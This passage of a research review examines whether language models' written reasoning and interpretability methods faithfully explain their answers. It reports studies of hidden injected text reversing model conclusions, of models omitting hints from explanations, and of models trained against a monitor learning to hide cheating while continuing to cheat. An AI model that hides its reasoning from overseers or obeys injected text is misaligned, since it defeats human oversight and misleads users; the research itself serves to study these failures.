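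Huang and Deng tested five open models by hiding misleading text in the material that the models read before replying. The hidden text could reverse a reply's conclusion even when the verdict was correct and a separate program had verified it. Some replies stated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so comparing the stated verdict with the real one would not have revealed the problem. Warning the models about such text helped but did not prevent every reversal. Huang and Deng recommend that ordinary code derive the conclusion from the verdict and put it in the reply, whatever the model has written.

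### Checking a written chain with a solver

A solver can also check reasoning that a model has written in prose. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, do this one step at a time. A language model translates the problem and the chain into Prolog, a logic-programming language. Let P be the facts and premises established before a step, C the constraints at that point, and φ the step's claim. The step follows if

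P ∧ C ∧ ¬φ

has no solution, because the claim then cannot be false while everything before it is true. If there is a solution, it is a counterexample. For instance, a chain might argue that Ann speaks at 9 and that Bob therefore speaks at 10. The solver would reject the second claim and return the schedule Ann 9, Cy 10, Bob 11.

The translation may be wrong here too, so SymDiag makes two translations, one directly from the text and one from a stricter restatement of each step. It compares them and checks whether an apparent error disappears under a small rewording that still fits the text. If the error disappears, SymDiag attributes it to the translation instead of the reasoning. Translation errors affected 20.1% of cases at first, but almost none after three rounds of these checks.

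SymDiag had an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100 on 240 chains that people had checked by hand and labelled faithful or unfaithful. It scored higher than a language model acting as judge and programs that rate answers with a single number. Cui and colleagues call a chain "faithful" if its final answer is correct and it contains no verifiable defect. This is a standard for the justification question. It would count an accurate report of mistaken reasoning as unfaithful, and would count a flawless proof as faithful even if the model composed it after guessing the answer.

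SymDiag also sends the errors back to the model to correct the chain, which improved the models' answers over several rounds. But if a model keeps its answer and only repairs the argument, the new argument cannot have produced the original answer.

### A valid step and a step that matters

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose explanation of why √144 = 12 included the step 144 = 12 × 12. That step is valid and justifies the answer, but the model still answered 12 when researchers deleted it, so the answer did not depend on the step.

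The deletion shows that the step was unnecessary, but not that it did nothing in the original run. Barez and colleagues note that language models often have several routes to the same result, and when one is blocked, another can take over. The model may have used the step in the original run and recalled the square root from memory only after the step was deleted.

In other cases, an invalid step determines the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning chains that had led to correct answers and inserted an error, such as changing a 2 to a 7. They deleted everything after the error and had the model continue from there. Sometimes it carried the wrong number through to a wrong answer. A solver would reject such a chain, but the chain helps explain why the model gave that answer.

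Barez and colleagues set out four requirements for a chain of thought to explain an answer. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the chain, the chain must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. They are inconsistent about soundness. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they also list it among conditions that are jointly necessary. Soundness seems not to be required, since an accurate account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning.

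Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 by how they use chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Barez and colleagues want any claim that a chain explains an answer to come with a test, but they do not want researchers to stop using chains.

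### Causes that the chain leaves out

A simple way to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer is to give the model a hint. In a 2023 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on later questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote explanations that justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

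Chen and co-authors tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked questions with and without a hint, such as "the answer is C", and selected the cases where the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Jia and Mu, citing the same research, give a rate below 20%, perhaps because the rate differed between types of hint. In another 2025 experiment, Chua and Evans found that training a model to reason at length made it more likely to mention hints. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training.

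All these models are now old. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests on the leading closed models because, as Amonkar and colleagues note, developers release at most a summary of the models' reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose the hint "the answer is C" leads a model to examine option C first. The model works through C in writing, finds that it fits, and chooses it for that reason. The chain omits why the model started with C, but the steps it contains led to the answer.

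Barez and colleagues respond that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If a loan applicant asks whether her postcode affected a refusal, she can't find out from a chain that omits it, even if every step in the chain affected the decision. But an engineer who wants to know whether correcting a particular step would change the result may be able to use an incomplete chain.

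Barez and colleagues acknowledge that someone monitoring a model for misconduct can find an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, even if that reasoning leaves out other influences on the model. But they caution that when researchers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat.

### When the answer depends on the chain

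Some researchers think that a model's written reasoning is more informative on hard problems. A model can often answer an easy question without intermediate steps, but on a hard one it may need to write down partial results and use them later. Those results would then help produce the answer.

Jia and Mu's experiment supports this. They inserted errors into reasoning chains written by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, and collected 21,238 continuations. The table compares the model's usual accuracy with how often it followed an inserted error to a wrong answer.

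| Type of question | Usual accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison varies both the type of problem and the type of error, because the researchers altered numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others. They therefore also tested each type of error on both easy and hard problems. The model followed altered numbers in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. It followed false statements in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics and 40.9% on the hard reasoning tasks.

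When the model did not follow the error, it either ignored it or corrected it. The difference matters because a correction shows that the model took the chain into account, but it was hard to measure. The share of these cases classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave to the language model that judged them. The rate of following the error was the same under all the instructions. Even so, a wrong answer on a hard problem can have causes other than following the error. In one sample of cases from hard reasoning tasks, all labelled by an automatic rule as following the error, people judged that the model had ignored it in 40%.

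A second small model showed a similar pattern. A third, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, followed errors much less often, with a smaller difference between easy and hard tasks. The percentages for these small models may not hold for much larger ones.

Barez and colleagues also note that a chain can help a model even if its content is irrelevant. In some experiments, models solved more problems after producing filler such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra text gave them more computation. Extra computation cannot explain the cases in which changing a single number in the chain changed the answer accordingly. But because of it, better accuracy with a chain is not enough to show that the model used the chain's content.

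### Removing what two runs have in common

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside models as they answered questions, once directly and once after writing out a chain of reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the numbers in a layer into a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries. These entries are called features, and researchers treat each as roughly one concept.

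They recorded which features were active at the moment of answering in both runs. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured the effect on the model's answer:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

In five small open models, removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of other features chosen at random. But the amount of overlap between the two runs predicted the size of this effect poorly. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues also found examples where a feature that mattered to the answer did not appear in the written chain.

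The results are therefore evidence against judging a chain by how closely it resembles what is active inside the network. They are weaker evidence about whether the chain caused the answer. The researchers used only questions for which both runs gave the same answer, and examined each run just before the model gave that answer. Some of the shared features may have represented the answer. If so, removing them would make the answer less likely regardless of what the chain contained.

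### Testing the tests

Measures of faithfulness also depend on which answers researchers include. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. Researchers then edit a step in each chain of reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. It does for 60 of the 80 correct answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The rate is therefore 75% for the correct answers alone and 65% for all 100.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for this gap. Let C be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the answer changed as it should after the edit. The gap is

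Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

In the example, this is (0.60 − 0.65 · 0.80) / 0.80 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Pan and Pan ran such a test on 1,000 arithmetic problems with the model GLM-5.3, and including only correct answers raised the measured rate by 7.4 points.

Jia and Mu also used only chains that had led to correct answers. This may have had the opposite effect on their results, because their model followed inserted errors more often on harder questions, and leaving out the questions it got wrong probably removed many of the hardest. The scoring method also matters. Pan and Pan cite a comparison in which a keyword rule gave a rate of 74.4% and a language model gave 69.7% for the same data, and switching between them reversed the ranking of models.

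To find out which measures of a chain's faithfulness are right, researchers need cases where they already know what influenced the answer. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) construct tasks where the model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. According to Pan and Pan, they use correct answers and answers that follow a wrong hint. If a hint suggests an unlikely wrong answer and the model gives that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it.

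*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which discusses this approach, warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its results on another. Testing on cases with known causes could show whether such a gain is real, but only for tasks in which the output reveals the cause. If a model could have reached the same answer in several ways, its output may not show which one it used, just as the outputs of the lender's two networks did not help tell them apart.

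## Symbolic accounts checked against the network's internal computation

The lender's two networks give the same output for every pair of incomes, but their outputs differ once an engineer changes a number inside them. The applicant's income fell from 3,000 euros to 1,000, while another customer's rose from 1,000 euros to 2,500. Both networks have a unit that measures a rise in income, and its value for the second customer is 1,500. The engineer copies that value into the same unit while each network is processing the applicant's file. The original network adds the rise to the fall and outputs 1,500 + 2,000 = 3,500. The replacement doubles the rise, subtracts this month's income and adds last month's, so it outputs 3,000 − 1,000 + 3,000 = 5,000.

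If a network measures the rise and the fall separately and then adds them, the result should be 3,500. This prediction is correct for the original network but wrong for the replacement. A symbolic account can explain how a network produced its output if the account's steps correspond to quantities inside the network and it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those quantities.

### Swapping activations between two sums

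*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a general method. Researchers first write an algorithm the network might be following, with a named variable for each intermediate result. They then look for a place in the network that might hold each variable, and test each match by intervention.

One example is a network that adds three numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Suppose researchers think that a group of neurons, L, holds S. They run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the values of the neurons in L, called activations. Then they run the network on 1, 2, 3, which normally gives 6, but overwrite L with the saved values. If L holds a + b, the network now adds 3 to 9 instead of to 3, so it outputs 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

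If L holds something else, the output will be different. The table also shows a second swap, with activations from 4, 7, 6.

| What L holds | Output for 1, 2, 3 with L from 4, 5, 6 | Output for 1, 2, 3 with L from 4, 7, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| b only | 9 | 11 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 17 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The first swap cannot distinguish "a only" from "b only", but the second can. To confirm the hypothesis completely, the researchers would have to check that

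C(x, with S from x′) = N(x, with L from x′)

for all inputs x and x′, where C is the algorithm and N the network. With 1,000 possible inputs, that makes a million swaps. If the equation always holds, and a similar one holds for the neurons that carry c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that every change to a variable in the algorithm has a matching change in the network with the same effect on the output.

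Researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps in a large network. They report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm abstracts the network exactly at 100% and approximately below that. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same measure for faithfulness. Unlike a surrogate's fidelity, interchange intervention accuracy can distinguish the lender's two networks, because it covers runs in which researchers have changed an internal quantity.

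Reading the values inside a network gives weaker evidence than changing them. Researchers commonly read them by training a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the activations. A probe might find that quantity in one part of the network because the network copies it there, even if no later step uses the copy. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

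They then applied their method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct answers came from an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step in a tree. A network based on BERT, an early language model, was right on 88% of the hardest test, while an older type of network was right on 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm's structure, while the older network showed no such structure.

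### Naming hidden neurons

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, start with a network's neurons and use logic to label them, whereas causal abstraction starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, with about 86% accuracy, and studied the 64 neurons in a layer near the output.

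For each neuron, researchers collected the images that produced at least 80% of its highest activation and those that produced at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in each image. A program then used concept induction, searching a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia concepts for a logical description that fitted the first group but not the second. For one neuron, the program returned "crosswalk". Other labels combined two concepts, such as "mountain and bushes".

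Dalal and colleagues treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on new images from a Google search. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of the images found by searching for it activated the neuron. The "crosswalk" neuron responded to 88.7% of the crosswalk images and 28.9% of the images found with other labels. Of the 64 neurons, 20 had confirmed labels and 14 had not responded to any image in the original collection. In a second test on held-out images, 19 of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels responded significantly more strongly to their own concept than to others. The exception was the "building" neuron, which responded to 81% of the building images and 73% of the others.

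Passing both tests does not make a label the right one. The researchers also obtained labels from GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses a network trained on images and text. One neuron received three different labels:

| Method | Label | Images with the label that activated the neuron | Other images that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | night table | 90.4% | 56.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | dresser | 95.3% | 66.2% |
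| GPT-4 | bedroom | 97.6% | 63.0% |

All three labels passed both tests, presumably because bedrooms tend to contain night tables and dressers. The tests therefore don't show that the network was responding to night tables in particular. Testing it on images of night tables in shops and of bedrooms without night tables would help to distinguish between the labels.

A neuron can also respond to many things besides its label. Dalal and colleagues therefore give each label an error margin, the share of images without the concept that still activate the neuron. For "buffet", the margin is 12.4% when the neuron reaches a fifth of its highest activation. They conclude that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but this does not follow. If 10 out of 1,000 images showed a buffet and the neuron responded to all 10, it would also respond to about 123 of the other 990,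 so more than nine in ten of its detections would be wrong.

Combining neurons gives more precise results. One of the neurons that responded to skyscrapers also responded to 70% of other images. Four such neurons were all active for 81% of skyscraper images but only 13% of other images. This suggests that the network spreads information about skyscrapers over several neurons.

All of these tests measure which images activate a neuron, not what the network does with the activation. To find out whether the network relies on the "night table" neuron to recognise bedrooms, an engineer could set that neuron to the value it has for a kitchen and see whether the network's answer changes. Without such a test, the label is a hypothesis about what the neuron's activity indicates, and the neuron may have little effect on the answer.

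### Turning filters into rules

Other researchers combine internal units into rules. Image networks often contain filters, which slide over an image and respond wherever a certain pattern appears. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) showed that a logic program can approximate how filters in several layers work together. The program lost some information, particularly when it chained approximations of several layers. The researchers suggested using the rules to choose which filters to study more closely.

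*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) surveys research on how networks work internally and connects it with systems that turn internal representations into executable rules. One such system, NeSyFOLD, records how strongly each filter in a late layer responds to each training image and converts the responses to "on" or "off". A rule learner then looks for rules that reproduce the classification from these values, such as "bathroom if filter 12 is on and filter 40 is off". Finally, the system names each filter after the objects in the images that activate it most. NeSyViT extends the approach to vision transformers, which are image networks that use attention.

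In NeSyFOLD, the rules replace the network's last layers, so they determine the new system's answers. If an engineer switches a filter off, the system does exactly what the rules specify. But this is again a downstream reasoner, with the filters as its neural component, and its derivations do not explain why a filter was on.

The rules also may not explain how the original network used its filters. Its last layers received each filter's exact strength, not just "on" or "off". They may also have relied on a different filter that is usually on when filter 12 is, just as a surrogate can use pensions when the network uses contracts. To check, an engineer would have to switch filter 12 off in the original network and see whether the answer changes as the rule predicts.

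### How a language model added 36 and 59

Neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what each one represents. Researchers can address this by training a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original network but is easier to interpret. Marra and colleagues suggest using replacement models to study how a neural component produced its symbols.

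*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes the version that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues developed at Anthropic. They replace the model's fully connected layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is a two-layer network. Its large first layer produces features, and only a few are active at any time, as in the sparse autoencoder described earlier. For a given prompt, researchers trace which active features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to the answer. This produces a graph of the computation, parts of which they can test by suppressing or strengthening the features in the original model.

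*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. When asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95, and the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum from the approximate size of the two numbers. The other used only the last digits. It contained features that work like entries in an addition table, so that adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 favours an answer ending in 5.

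Neither path is enough alone, but together they determine the answer. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95. The estimate can be rough, as long as the range covers no more than ten numbers.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn its own way of doing the sums.

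Both accounts of the sum are symbolic, since each consists of named quantities and rules that anyone can follow on paper. The model's account is the better answer to the justification question because it proves that the sum is 95, but the traced computation contradicts it as an answer to the mechanism question. An account of the mechanism therefore needs to be constrained by evidence from inside the network, whether it uses symbols or neurons.

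An interchange intervention could distinguish the two methods. Suppose an engineer took the last-digit result from a run on 36 + 50, where 6 + 0 = 6 with no carry, and inserted it into a run on 36 + 59. With the school method, the carried 1 would disappear too, so the answer would be 86. With parallel paths, the estimate would still be between 88 and 97, so the answer would be 96.

Lindsey and colleagues ran similar interventions on several prompts. In one, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", or the features for "small" with those for "hot", the answers changed accordingly. According to an online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the switch to synonyms required about four times the usual activation. Activation this strong may put the model into a state that ordinary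 text never produces. The intervention shows what the features can do, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contributed to the original answer.

### What a traced graph leaves out

A replacement model does not reproduce the original perfectly, so the researchers add the difference back in as error terms to make the graph lead to the original answer. Nobody knows what these terms represent, so they could hide an important step. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph can therefore show what information the model moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the word it came from.

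Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic adds that, even for short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, and that people need a few hours to understand the resulting graph. The addition example is therefore good evidence about one kind of sum in one model, but it does not show that researchers can explain any given answer this way, and prompts with readable graphs may not be typical of the rest.

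People have to name the features, usually by looking at the texts that activate them. These names can mislead, just as the label "night table" can, and even an intervention may not reveal the mistake. Yavuz (2026) gives an example in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, in which a small language model had to choose between two answers, such as Paris and Stockholm, to questions about capitals.

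Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions about capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. If the neurons had stored which city was the right answer, values from a question about another country should have disrupted it. Their values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed them to be close to their usual level, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to the question. An engineer who had only set the neurons to zero might have concluded that they store facts about capitals.

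This also shows why the choice of intervention matters. Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it normally contributes, including any constant signal that later layers rely on. Replacing its value with the one from a similar run keeps that constant signal and changes only what differs between the runs.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with perfect interventions, several explanations can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The aim was to find which such sequence of logical steps the network used, and where.

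One study first tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and running what was left. It found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. On average, each could be consistently read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 ways. The study then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, with 159 such matches in total.

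The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network in this comparison had exactly one reading. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

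These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units, and many of the circuits may overlap. A circuit that works alone may also not be the one the complete network relies on. The researchers suggest stricter standards to address this, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify each part it leaves out.

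The freedom to choose what counts as a variable makes the problem worse. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) allows a variable to correspond to a mixture of neurons, because real networks often spread information over many of them. But as shown earlier, the lender's replacement network contains a mixture of neurons that always equals the fall in income. An engineer who holds that mixture at 2,000 while increasing the rise to 1,500 gets 3,500, as in the original network, so the swap no longer distinguishes the two networks.

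Yavuz looked for alternative explanations in trained language models, in response to an essay by Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. Goodfire's researchers had asked a model with 32 billion parameters a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was "Scar". When they removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

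Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to find Simba first and then Scar. He ran the model on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into a run on the full question. In 26 of 32 cases across three small models, the answer then began with the result of the first step, such as "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

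He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the question about *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it.

The results don't establish that these models contain two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if a model only slightly preferred the correct answer, either half of the group could be enough to change its answer. Consistent with this explanation, two separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference was weaker, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, and he calls the study pilot-scale.

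Researchers' choices also affect which circuit they find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the estimated effect of a component varied widely from one input to another. The usual methods for finding circuits amplified this variation, so small changes in the data or settings led to very different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are.

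*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether circuits that look different can still do the same job. It varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The paper focuses on explanations that a company files with a regulator. Given its result, two careful engineers could file different accounts of the same model, and the regulator would have no obvious way to choose between them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation of a circuit is complete, minimal or general. It proposes borrowing measures from statistics, such as the share of a model's behaviour that a circuit accounts for.

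### Whether an explanation has to be unique

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar in mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system differently but predict the same motion. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer may not care which of two groups of neurons she uses if both work.

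This view is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what happened in a particular run. Two accounts that place the same step in different neurons describe that run differently, even if either would help an engineer control the model. Damaging one group of neurons could then have effects that follow from only one of the accounts. Further interventions can in principle distinguish between such accounts, though nobody knows how many would be needed for large models.

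The researchers acknowledge that their experiments on tiny networks may not carry over to large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. McCracken and colleagues' finding that Clock and Pizza share a common algorithm is a partial answer, because several accounts can all be correct if they describe the same computation at different levels of detail.

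Even when several accounts survive, others can be ruled out. If inserting the last-digit result from 36 + 50 into a run on 36 + 59 produces 96, the model did not carry a 1 from the last-digit step in that sum. This holds even if many descriptions of the model's approximate path are still possible, and correct answers alone could not have established it.
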